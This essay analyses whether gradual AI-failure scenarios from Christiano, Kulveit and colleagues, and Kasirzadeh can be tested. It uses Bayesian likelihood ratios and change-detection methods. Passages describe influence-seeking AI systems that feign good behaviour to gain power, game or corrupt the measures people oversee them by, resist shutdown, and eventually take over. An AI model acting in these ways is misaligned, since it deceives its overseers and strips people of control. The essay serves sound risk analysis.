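# Self-sealing predictions in gradual AI failure scenarios

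## Gradual-failure scenarios and the charge that they are self-sealing

In gradual-failure scenarios, humans lose control of society to artificial intelligence (AI) systems step by step, without a sudden takeover at the start. Companies, governments and private people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. Each step looks reasonable, or at least familiar, and by the time people want to change course, they no longer can. These scenarios belong to the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Writers in that field have mostly worried about deliberate misuse of AI, or about a very capable AI system with the wrong goals seizing power before anyone can respond.

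In the early stage of such a scenario, what people can observe resembles familiar social, economic or political trouble, such as lobbying, job losses or distrust of the news. One objection is that ordinary trouble never stops, so the scenario will seem to come true every year, whether or not anything unusual is happening, and a believer could keep finding confirmation in the news indefinitely. This objection concerns whether the prediction can be checked, which doesn't settle whether the scenario is correct.

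### Three scenarios

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described AI failure in two parts. The first, "going out with a whimper", is caused by proxies, measurable quantities that people pursue in place of the things they care about. Machine learning, which trains software by trial and error, is much better at raising profits or lowering the number of reported crimes than at making customers better off or preventing crime. For a while people notice the gap and correct the measure. Later the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and are left to automated systems, companies profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and people lose their influence over where society is heading. The second part, "going out with a bang", concerns influence-seeking systems. These are AI systems whose behaviour tends to increase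 their own power or reach, whatever task people gave them. Training may favour such systems, because doing well at the task is a good way to gain influence. Early on they are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money, and a clear warning shot, a visible but recoverable failure that reveals a larger danger, might bring a response. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and the remaining influence-seeking systems are too sophisticated for anyone to remove. Christiano also sketches a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order to their automated forces and nothing happens.

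*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of human influence that requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises the account by domain. In the economy, AI systems replace human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content arrives in large volumes and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an effective AI-run bureaucracy emerges and leaves no room for democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes effectively irreversible. The scenario starts from present conditions and follows what Kulveit and colleagues call "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" (quoted in Jedlička, 2026).

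In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She likens this to the slow boiling of a frog. In her illustration, set in 2040, convincing fakes have degraded public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, governments fail to coordinate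 a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story ends in the breakdown of civilisation rather than in rule by AI systems, so it fits the definition of gradual failure only loosely, but its early stage raises the same difficulty.

### The charge

The worry that these scenarios are self-sealing starts with Christiano's remark that, over the short term, the forces slowly taking over from people "do not look so different from (e.g.) corporate lobbying" that harms the public. He expects well-informed people to disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

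In the LessWrong comments on Christiano's post (paulfchristiano, 2019), Zvi asked whether it described a future catastrophe or was "just a description of current events", and leaned towards thinking that the decline had already begun. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, pointed out that organisations have always chased what is easy to measure and that companies have always sought influence, usually within limits that others manage to enforce. He called these "perennial issues" that powerful AI might make better or worse. Zvi thus saw present-day troubles as a sign that the process was under way, while Baumann saw the same troubles as a reason to doubt that AI would add much to it.

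Baumann's position is close to the benign rival, the hypothesis that the same troubles have ordinary causes and will not end in loss of human control. Gradual-failure scenarios need to be compared with this hypothesis. For example, the owner of an old house finds hairline cracks in the plaster and fears that the foundation is failing. The benign rival is that plaster shrinks and cracks with the seasons, which would also explain what the owner found.

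With the rival in place, the charge against gradual-failure scenarios runs as follows.

1. The scenario predicts that its early stage will consist of ordinary-looking trouble.
2. Ordinary-looking trouble occurs in any case, including in a world where the benign rival is true.
3. So the occurrence of such trouble cannot count against the scenario.
4. So the scenario is immune to evidence.

Critics have also called the scenarios vague, which is a different charge from calling them self-sealing, because even a precise prediction, such as the minute of tomorrow's sunrise, can't help us choose between two theories that both make it. Richard Ngo, rereading Christiano's post, found it "all very vague", because he couldn't tell from a phrase about systems going off the rails what those systems would be doing, or which shocks society could survive. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and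 colleagues, leave out most of the social processes, such as organised resistance, that could slow or redirect the trend.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative an observation is. It is the probability of the observation if the scenario is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose hairline cracks appear in 90 of every 100 old houses with failing foundations and in 88 of every 100 with sound ones. The ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.88, or about 1.02. An observation with a ratio near 1 is uninformative evidence and should barely change the owner's belief in either direction. Now suppose badly skewed door frames appear in 40 of every 100 houses with failing foundations and in 2 of every 100 with sound ones. The ratio is 20, so an owner who finds one should call a surveyor.

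Lobbying scandals are like the cracks, at least while they stay at their usual level. Citing this year's scandal as a sign of gradual failure adds almost no support for the scenario. Showing that the scandal had ordinary-looking causes does equally little to undermine it, since the scenario predicts those too. Scandals would be more informative if the scenario predicted much more such trouble than its rival does, and Christiano does think that AI will make matters worse. In his reply to Baumann, he described current machine learning as largely trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours whatever is easy to measure. He did not say how much worse matters would get or how soon, so the step from "such trouble occurs anyway" to "such trouble is uninformative" holds up reasonably well for familiar amounts of it.

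### From uninformative to immune

The claim that the scenario is immune to evidence is much harder to defend. The argument's earlier steps cover only one kind of observation, the ordinary-looking troubles of the early stage. The scenario would be immune only if no observation of any kind could count against it.

Philosophers call a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The owner's fear that the foundation is sinking is falsifiable, even though the cracks the owner noticed first are a poor test of it. A surveyor can fix a marker to the wall and measure its height for several years. If the height doesn't change, the foundation is not sinking.

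The late stages of gradual-failure scenarios look nothing like ordinary trouble. Examples include armies that no longer carry out orders, and simultaneous blackouts on three continents followed by wars that no government can stop. The rival, benign account gives no reason to expect any of this. Each scenario therefore has a divergence point, a time or condition from which it and the benign account predict clearly different observations. If AI systems came to run most of the economy and the armed forces, and people could still overrule them whenever they chose, decade after decade, that would be strong evidence against the scenarios.

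Christiano was more explicit about the late stage in the comments than in the post itself. Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, complained there that the wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies seizing control, and he cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps about a year after humans lost the ability to steer. He conceded that the whimper half of his post was misleading because it dwelt on a period that could look brief to an onlooker. With these comments taken into account, his scenario ends in events that could not be mistaken for lobbying.

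Still, the late stages of these scenarios only partly answer the charge that the predictions are self-sealing. Christiano writes that even the cascade of failures may be hard to distinguish, in its immediate consequences, from the breakdown of any complex and brittle system, or from a war. For him the main difference appears afterwards, when the influence-seeking systems remain and people cannot get rid of them. That evidence would come too late to be useful. The timing is also unspecified. Kasirzadeh states that the time axis in her diagram of the two hypotheses is purely illustrative and has no units. This is a fair admission of ignorance, but it leaves no year by which a continued absence of collapse would count against the account. She proposes monitoring for thresholds at which accumulated disruptions become dangerous, but leaves the task of locating those thresholds to other work.

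The scenarios are therefore falsifiable in principle, though the observations most available today provide little evidence for or against them. Whether they are also self-sealing depends on how the people who believe them treat evidence. A belief is self-sealing when its holder counts every possible observation as support or explains it away. The homeowner's belief becomes self-sealing if they take cracks as proof of a failing foundation, smooth walls as proof that the damage is hidden, and a clean survey as proof that the surveyor was careless. The marker on the wall could still test the claim about the foundation, but the owner is no longer willing to let any result count against it.

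The text of a gradual-failure scenario is not enough to show that the scenario is self-sealing, though it may contain claims that a reader could use in a self-sealing way. Christiano includes the appearance of prosperity among the automated economy's goals, and he suggests that people who catch small failures early may never see a medium-sized warning shot. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. These are reasonable claims about a complicated process, but a determined believer could use them to treat growth, calm and improvement as just as consistent with the early stage as trouble.

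## Why the scenarios expect their early stages to look ordinary

An ordinary-looking early stage is more suspect if the author added it to protect the scenario from awkward facts than if it follows from the process the scenario describes. *What failure looks like* gives five separate reasons to expect such a stage, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops some of them further. The reasons differ in how much evidence would be lost. Under some, people would still have accurate figures, which would look like those of a society with familiar problems, while under others the figures would become misleading.

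### Familiar causes and small steps

The ways that proxies diverge from what people care about are familiar. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning widens the gap between persuading and helping because software can search through far more strategies than a person could.

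Christiano compares the results with lobbying and with principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acting on another person's behalf has interests of their own. For example, an estate agent who wants a quick sale may advise a client to accept a low offer. One of Christiano's cases resembles the familiar problem of rich people with flattering advisers. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change something in the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have had an effect.

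If AI strengthens a cause that is already at work, its first effects should look like effects people already know. That AI will strengthen the cause is a further assumption. Baumann suggested that trouble with hard-to-measure goals might be a limitation of current methods. Christiano agreed that it was not a necessary feature of AI, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson also disputes that smarter agents make principal-agent problems worse. If Christiano is right, the trouble should grow as automation spreads, and grow most where people rely most on automated measures. People could still observe this. If police lowered reported crime by discouraging complaints, a survey that asks households about burglaries would find the unreported ones.

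Kulveit and colleagues trace similar problems to institutions needing people less. Firms now need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat people tolerably well. Even with that restraint, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. If AI systems did most of the work, such campaigns would meet less resistance, but each one would still look like lobbying.

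Small steps make the change harder to recognise. Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" that society has gone wrong. Donald Hobson, commenting under Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), gave the example of an AI system for law enforcement. He saw no sharp line separating education programmes or reducing lead pollution from using tiny machines to rewire people's brains.

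These scenarios are gradual by definition, but the lack of consensus in them requires a further assumption. In Christiano's scenario, many people sense that something is wrong and popular movements push for reform, but the reforms are badly aimed, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. These are claims about politics, and Jedlička's complaint that such scenarios leave out organised resistance applies to them. Small steps also leave the historical record intact, so people can still compare one year with another, just as pencil marks on a door frame show a child's growth that the family may not notice from day to day.

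Kasirzadeh compares a system near a critical threshold to a glass under increasing pressure, which shatters abruptly. Even a good record of the rising pressure wouldn't show how much more the system could take before failing.

### When the measurements become misleading

Familiar causes and small steps leave people's measurements accurate. Christiano's remark that the automated economy optimises for the appearance of prosperity is more troubling, because it implies that some measurements would become inaccurate. The remark follows closely from the rest of his account, in which people judge how society is doing by measures such as income and reported crime, and set the same measures as targets for automated systems. It is as if the owner of the old house paid a builder according to the height of the marker on the wall, and the builder could move the marker. In *What failure looks like*, law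 enforcement eventually creates a false sense of security by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, and legislation comes to seem effective because it has weakened people's ability to perceive problems.

The scenarios make a separate assumption about how far the distortion spreads. A system has more reason to distort the measures on which people reward it than figures that nobody uses as targets. Its first attempts would probably be clumsy. In the comments under Christiano's post, Hobson described a system that lowers reported crime by making the report form longer. He argued that people would quickly realise what it was doing and would have to correct it many times before it found a method they didn't notice. Those corrections would leave a trail of evidence.

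Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder problem, in which the figures are accurate but people read too much into them. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but lose economic influence relative to AI systems. Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units of spending in an economy. The economy then grows tenfold, and people direct 300 of the 1,000 units. They can buy more than three times as much, but their share has dropped from 90% to 30%. Someone who looked only at growth and living standards would miss this loss of influence.

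The early stage might even look better than ordinary. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that relied on AI systems might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. For culture, the comparison is with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

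Growth could hide a shift of power if AI both raises output and replaces workers. For people to stay rich in the meantime, they must also own capital or receive a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues call this less extreme version of the transition relative disempowerment. The shift should still show up in the national accounts as a fall in labour's share of gross domestic product. Their paper reports that this share has stayed at around 60% in the US for over a century, and in relative disempowerment it gradually tends towards zero. A fall to 20% would be hard to mistake for business as usual, although it wouldn't by itself show that people had lost control.

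They also propose measuring human influence more directly, but admit that many institutions offer no external reference point. The checking could itself come to depend on AI, since people may need further AI systems to review an AI system's decisions. The milder problem would then turn into Christiano's, because people could no longer be sure the figures were accurate.

### Well-behaved systems and missing warnings

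Influence-seeking systems would mislead people by behaving well. A weak one might earn money for its owners, or give sensible policy advice so that people consult it more often. Christiano points out that tests may not help much, because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. To catch these systems, people or their automated tools must understand something the systems don't, and they could lose that advantage as the systems improve.

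Once capable influence-seeking systems exist, their early good behaviour follows from the mechanism. The scenario also assumes that training will produce such systems. Christiano doesn't know how often it will, though he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. He also finds some reassurance in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. This kind of concealment also appears outside gradual scenarios. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on the post, noted that the sequence closely matches the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older story of an AI system that prepares covertly, turns on its makers and takes over.

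People should still see failures by systems that act too early or hide their aims badly. John Maxwell, also in the comments, pointed to an AI system trained on a boat-racing game, which collected power-ups for points and never completed the race properly. He argued that a system trying to fool its trainers would have finished the race. Christiano replied that he was mostly worried that training might happen to select influence-seeking behaviour. The boat is weak evidence against that worry because the worry concerns systems with a detailed understanding of the world. But if such systems vary in ability, some should have the wrong aims and conceal them poorly. Christiano expects a few cases of this kind, such as a law enforcement system that abruptly starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down.

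By fixing small problems competently, people could also prevent the medium-sized failures that would serve as warning shots. Suppose engineers discover that an automated purchasing system has been overpaying a supplier, and they correct it. The larger fraud that would have exposed a general problem then never happens. This explanation needs an assumption that the mechanism doesn't supply, namely that repairs remove the symptom but leave the underlying tendency in place. If repairs also removed the tendency, they would prevent the catastrophe. The benign rival predicts the same calm, because it assumes that competent repairs work.

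The small failures and their repairs would remain on record. Similar faults should keep returning in new forms if the tendency survived, and become rarer if it was really cured. The loss of medium-sized failures would matter most for politics. Christiano expects people to understand the general danger without being able to say how large it is. Precautions may be expensive, so governments may wait for a clear warning before acting.

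### How long the ordinary appearance could last

In the comments, Christiano put limits on how thoroughly and how long appearances could deceive people. Shulman quoted one of Christiano's earlier essays, in which an AI system tasked with making the world look good on screen tampers with the sensors instead of improving the world. It might, for example, work with an outside attacker who corrupts a camera. Christiano replied that the essay described the problem, not the most likely outcome. He thought people would probably avoid such overt failures for a long time, even if they failed to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He argued that most plausible paths to corrupting sensors pass through intermediate stages with "hints of corruption". A weaker AI system could recognise these hints, and training would then penalise the behaviour. He expected this protection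 to break down eventually, but "quite late".

This concession restores much of the evidence that seemed lost, because in the early stage cameras, audits and statistics would mostly record what happened, and attempts to falsify them would leave traces. Some difficulty remains, because Christiano also said that the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong. A film can accurately show a factory without showing what the factory is for, and to see the deeper problem, people would have to grasp facts too complicated for humans to understand.

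Christiano thought the troubled period could be as short as a year or so because he expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technological progress sped up enormously. A period this short fits poorly with Zvi's suggestion that the decline is already under way. It also limits how long a believer can keep describing ordinary trouble as the last stage before a takeover, but it would leave observers little time to gather evidence.

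Shulman doubted there would be much of a middle period because he thought the intermediate states were unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they have lost the power to reverse such harms, they will go on to lose nearly all control of the future. The only lasting mixture he could imagine was geographical. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control, and both arrangements might last.

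Another commenter on the post, SoerenMind, tended to agree that the world would eventually reach one of these extremes but questioned the optimistic case. A fairly well-aligned system asked to solve alignment might aim at the wrong thing, so the plan would probably work only if people could check its solutions.

This disagreement affects the evidence because a gradual scenario is hard to test when its middle period is long and ambiguous. If Shulman is right, observers would soon see either rapid repair or a rapid loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires a longer middle period, which they think is possible because a firm or country that restores human control may lose ground to competitors that don't. People might therefore be able to reverse each step and still decline to do it. The disagreement depends mainly on whether people who can still turn back would manage to do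 so together.

### Where the resemblance ends

Some late stages would look less like ordinary trouble than others. In the quieter of Christiano's endings, leaders who find that the military has ignored an order may panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on equally automated institutions and may fail too. Other versions would be less obvious to the people living through them. Christiano allows for bloodless revolutions in which influence-seeking systems act legally or deceive people. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, imagined a takeover that worked mostly by persuasion, with people agreeing to their own deaths, possibly without understanding that they had. Even then, the population figures would be very different from those the rival, benign explanation predicts.

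In the late stage that Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy is, on paper, wealthy. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining supply chains that people need to survive. Necessities become unaffordable, though virtual entertainment and pleasure-inducing drugs may be abundant. People can't follow the law without help from AI, and governments remove them from decisions because human involvement causes errors and delays. Unlike in an ordinary recession, hardship would spread while output grew. Unequal societies already show a mild form of this, so observers would have to judge by its scale. The onset could be hard to date, because shortages might appear gradually and unevenly, beginning with higher prices for resource-intensive goods.

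Most of these late-stage predictions have no dates, but Kulveit and colleagues quote a related forecast that does. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a 50% probability to a future in which humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. He thinks the most likely route is automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He placed 80% of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. If his scenario were true, the chance of people still being alive in 2051 would be about 20%. Under the benign rival it would be close to 100%, leaving other catastrophes aside. The likelihood ratio is about 0.2, so human survival to 2051 would cut the odds in favour of his scenario to about a fifth.

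## How much ordinary-looking evidence can show, and how long it takes

A year of ordinary-looking trouble has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change anyone's belief in a gradual-failure scenario. But if each year of trouble favoured the scenario slightly, many years together might show whether it is correct, and simple models can give a rough estimate of how many would be needed.

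### One year of trouble

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief. It has a simple form when a person expresses the belief as odds:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assigns a probability of 10% to a gradual-failure scenario and 90% to the benign rival, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The probability of a major lobbying scandal in the coming year is 0.95 if the scenario is true and 0.90 if the rival is true, so the likelihood ratio of a scandal is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. If a scandal happens, the odds rise to about 1.06 to 9, and the probability of the scenario rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

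A year without a scandal has a probability of 0.05 under the scenario and 0.10 under the rival, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. Observing such a year would lower the odds to 1 to 18 and the probability to 5.3%. This unlikely observation would change the probability almost ten times as much as the likely one, a year with a scandal.

These two results depend on each other. Before the year begins, the person should expect a scandal with a probability of 0.905, which is 10% of 0.95 plus 90% of 0.90. If they weight each possible later belief by its probability, 90.5% of 10.5% plus 9.5% of 5.3% comes to 10%, the belief they started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the general law in an essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The belief a person expects to hold after looking, averaged over everything they might see, must equal the belief they hold now. With H for the hypothesis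 and E for the observation, the law is

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The belief before looking is thus a weighted average of the two possible beliefs afterwards. If seeing E would raise the belief, not seeing E must lower it. LessWrong's entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

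Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they believed witches take care to appear virtuous. At most one of these observations can make guilt more probable.

The same constraint applies to anyone who cites a lobbying scandal in support of gradual failure. On these numbers, a scandal raises the probability of gradual failure by half a percentage point, and they must accept that a year without one would lower it by almost five. So even the early stage of the scenario could produce counterevidence, though this is unlikely because scandal-free years come only once in ten years even if the rival is true.

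### Adding sudden failure to the comparison

Many people who worry about AI give some probability to both sudden and gradual failure, and a calm period affects the two probabilities differently. Suppose dramatic signs, such as AI systems openly resisting their operators, would probably come before a sudden failure, so that the chance of a period without such signs is only 0.5 if a sudden failure is coming. The chance is 0.95 if a gradual failure is coming or if the benign rival hypothesis is true.

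| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of no dramatic signs | Belief after a quiet period | Belief after dramatic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failure | 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| Gradual failure | 10% | 0.95 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Benign rival | 80% | 0.95 | 84.0% | 42.1% |

After a quiet period, the probability of gradual failure has risen by half a percentage point, only because sudden failure has become less likely. The odds of gradual failure against the benign hypothesis remain 1 to 8, because the quiet was equally probable under both hypotheses. The total probability of AI failure, sudden and gradual together, has dropped from 20% to 16%.

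Among the futures in which AI fails, the gradual share has risen from a half to about two thirds, so the person can reasonably conclude that AI failure, if it comes, is now more likely to come slowly. They would be wrong to conclude that the quiet has made gradual failure more likely relative to things going well.

More quiet doesn't change this. After five such periods, with the same chances each time, the probability of sudden failure would be below 0.5% and that of gradual failure would be 11.1%. Quiet periods alone can never raise gradual failure above one ninth, because the benign hypothesis gains eight ninths of the probability that sudden failure loses. Someone who grew steadily more confident of gradual failure through decades of calm would need other evidence to justify that confidence.

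### Adding up the years

A likelihood ratio of 1.06 could still matter if it came up often enough. An unbroken run of 56 scandal years would multiply the odds by 20, which would take the person in the first example from 10% to 69%. Statisticians commonly treat a ratio of 20 as strong evidence. But under the scenario, a scandal-free year would still occur about once in 20 years, and each one would halve the odds. So even if the scenario is true, the person should expect to wait about 180 years for a ratio of 20.

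Recording only whether a scandal occurred discards information, because a year with one scandal counts the same as a year with thirty. It is better to measure a quantity every year, such as lobbying spending as a share of the economy. We write s for the typical size of its ordinary ups and downs (the standard deviation) and d for the amount by which the scenario would raise its average. We assume for now that d is constant and that the ups and downs follow a bell curve and are independent from year to year.

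It helps to work with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add where ratios multiply. A reading that lies x above the ordinary average contributes

(d × x − d²/2) / s²

to the log likelihood ratio. If the scenario is true, x averages d, so the expected contribution is d²/(2s²) a year. If the rival is true, x averages zero and the expected contribution is the same size but negative. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a natural logarithm of about 3.0, so dividing 3.0 by the yearly contribution gives the expected wait.

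| Shift in the average | Expected log likelihood ratio per year | Years to reach a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2s | 0.02 | about 150 |
| 0.5s | 0.125 | about 24 |
| 1s | 0.5 | about 6 |

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the wait four times as long. At a shift of 0.2s, a typical year has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, the same as the hairline cracks in the old house. People would be unlikely to notice a shift that small on a chart. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of methods for spotting changes in a stream of data, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) plot 500 readings followed by a shift of 0.1s and note that nobody could find the change by inspecting the samples.

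These waits are averages, and actual waits can vary widely. When the expected log ratio reaches 3.0, its standard deviation is about 2.4, whatever the size of the shift. So even if the scenario is true, at that point the ratio has a 50% chance of still being below 20, and about an 11% chance of being below 1, which would mean the evidence so far favours the rival.

### More indicators and a growing effect

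Gradual-failure scenarios predict trouble in many places at once, so observers can use more than one measurement. Ten indicators, each with a shift of 0.2s and independent noise, would supply ten times as much evidence a year as one, cutting the wait for a ratio of 20 from 150 years to 15.

Social and economic indicators seldom have independent noise, though, so a long list of worrying trends can contain much less evidence than its length suggests. A recession raises unemployment, strains public services and lowers trust in government, all in the same year. If the noise in every pair of the ten indicators has a correlation of 0.5, the ten together provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones, and the wait is about 82 years. With a thousand such indicators, the wait would still be about 75 years, because the noise they share never averages out.

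Correlated noise is useful when one indicator shares the noise but not the shift. Suppose complaints about insurers that use AI to settle claims have a correlation of 0.9 with complaints about insurers that still use human staff. Subtracting most of the second series from the first removes the fluctuations they share. If only the first series contains the shift of 0.2s, the wait drops from 150 years to about 28. This works only if the insurers with human staff are free of the effect, which would become harder to ensure as AI spread.

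A constant shift also describes most gradual scenarios poorly, because they predict that matters will get worse. Suppose the foundation of the old house sinks by 1 mm a year, and the owner checks the marker on the wall once a year with a ruler whose readings vary by 20 mm. The shift then grows by 0.05s a year. The owner can expect a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 after ten years and about 4.7 after fifteen, but the expected ratio passes 20 in year 19 and 400 in year 24. With a constant shift of 0.2s, going from 20 to 400 would take 150 years.

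*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) includes the more extreme case of a shift that grows exponentially. The time required then grows only with the logarithm of the amount of evidence required. This makes a scenario in which AI's effects compound easier to test, but most of the evidence still arrives late. In the house example, an observer has almost no evidence after ten years of measuring, and a critic could fairly call the owner's fear unsupported. Whether year 19 is soon enough depends on when the house becomes unsafe.

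### How soon an alarm could sound

So far the observers have known when the process would have begun, but in practice they would have to watch for a change that might start at any time, or never. Factories face the same problem with machines that may drift out of adjustment. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the first work on this problem to quality control in the 1920s and 1930s.

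The best-known method is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. An observer keeps a running total of the log likelihood ratio, resets it to zero whenever it drops below zero, and sounds an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. Before the change, each reading tends to favour the benign hypothesis. Without the resets, fifty normal years would leave a large negative total that later evidence would have to overcome.

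A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but gives more false alarms. In the example that Xie and colleagues plot, a threshold of 2 detects the 0.1s shift 60 readings after it begins at reading 500, while a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, since the average delay for a shift that small at the same threshold is about 200 readings.

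Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how good this trade could possibly be. He measured false alarms by γ (gamma), the average number of readings before a false alarm if nothing ever changes. He measured delay by the worst case, over all possible starting times and all possible readings beforehand. If I is the expected log likelihood ratio per reading after the change, then no method that keeps its false alarms at least γ readings apart on average can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

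ln γ / I

when γ is large. Lorden also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to the moment when a language model starts making things up, gives a plain reading of the formula. Each reading supplies I units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms γ readings apart requires ln γ units before anyone sounds the alarm. The paper estimates that its signal supplies about 3.5 units for each token, a word or piece of a word. At a shift of 0.2s, a yearly social indicator would take 175 years to supply as much.

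Suppose a government takes a monthly reading that would shift by one standard deviation, so I is 0.5. If it accepts one false alarm a century, or one in 1,200 readings, the formula gives a delay of about 14 months. If it accepts one a decade, the delay is about 10 months. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms saves less than five months, so with a signal this strong it makes sense to be fairly strict. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and a fuller calculation for CUSUM shortens both delays by about three months.

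Christiano thought the troubled period might last only a year or so. A delay of 11 to 14 months would take up about all of it, and yearly statistics would be useless. If his timing is right, observers need much more frequent or much more sensitive readings. If the period is longer, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, slower indicators could still help.

Weak signals take longer to detect. With yearly readings, a shift of 0.2s and one false alarm a century, CUSUM would take about 36 years on average to sound. The formula gives 230 years, which is longer than the average wait for a false alarm, but it isn't accurate in this range. An alarm would be weak grounds for costly action, because CUSUM would also sound about once a century with nothing wrong.

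A government might care less about the average time between false alarms than about the chance of having any during a long monitoring period. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower limit on the detection delay in that case. The limit grows with the logarithm of the period's length and with the logarithm of one over the accepted chance of a false alarm. Doubling the period therefore raises the limit about as much as halving the accepted chance.

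Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a tradeoff between being "trigger-happy" and waiting so long to avoid false alarms that a real change goes undetected. For gradual AI failure, a false alarm might mean restricting useful technology for no reason, while a late alarm might come when people could no longer act on it. The mathematics shows how reducing one risk increases the other, but not which risk matters more. Someone who sets a high threshold for evidence of gradual failure may be making a reasonable choice about false alarms, but the absence of an alarm is then less reassuring.

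### Where the probabilities come from

The main weakness of these calculations is that the probabilities are judgements. There are no data on societies that lost control to AI systems, so no one can count how often lobbying scandals occur in them. People could even disagree about whether a scandal is evidence for or against the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues allow that a society run increasingly by AI could have less crime and less petty corruption for a while. If someone therefore gave a scandal a probability of 0.85 under the scenario and kept 0.90 for the rival, a scandal would lower their belief in the scenario from 10% to 9.5%, and a year without one would raise it to 14.3%.

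Both sets of numbers follow the rules of probability. Conservation of expected evidence requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other, so it can't show which numbers are right. It does rule out using the first set in years with scandals and the second in years without them. The best protection against switching is to write the numbers down before the year begins.

Observers must also estimate what normal looks like. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) tested methods that learn the ordinary level from the data as it arrives. In its simulations, the methods detected changes faster when the changes came after 100 readings than after 25, because they had a better record to compare with. Official US figures on labour's share of income go back many decades. A new measure of how often officials defer to AI systems would have a much shorter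 record, although it might be more relevant to the scenarios.

### The benign rival has many versions

The benign alternatives to gradual AI failure include that AI changes little, that it replaces many workers but voters tax the profits, and that an ageing population explains most of the trends. The comparison should use the average probability of an observation across all the benign hypotheses, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

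Suppose a fall of ten percentage points in labour's share of income over a decade has a probability of 0.6 under gradual failure and 0.02 under a stable version of the rival hypothesis. The likelihood ratio would then be 30. But suppose one fifth of the rival's weight belongs to a version with heavy automation and sound government, under which the probability is 0.3. The average probability under the rival is then 0.076, and the ratio is about 8.

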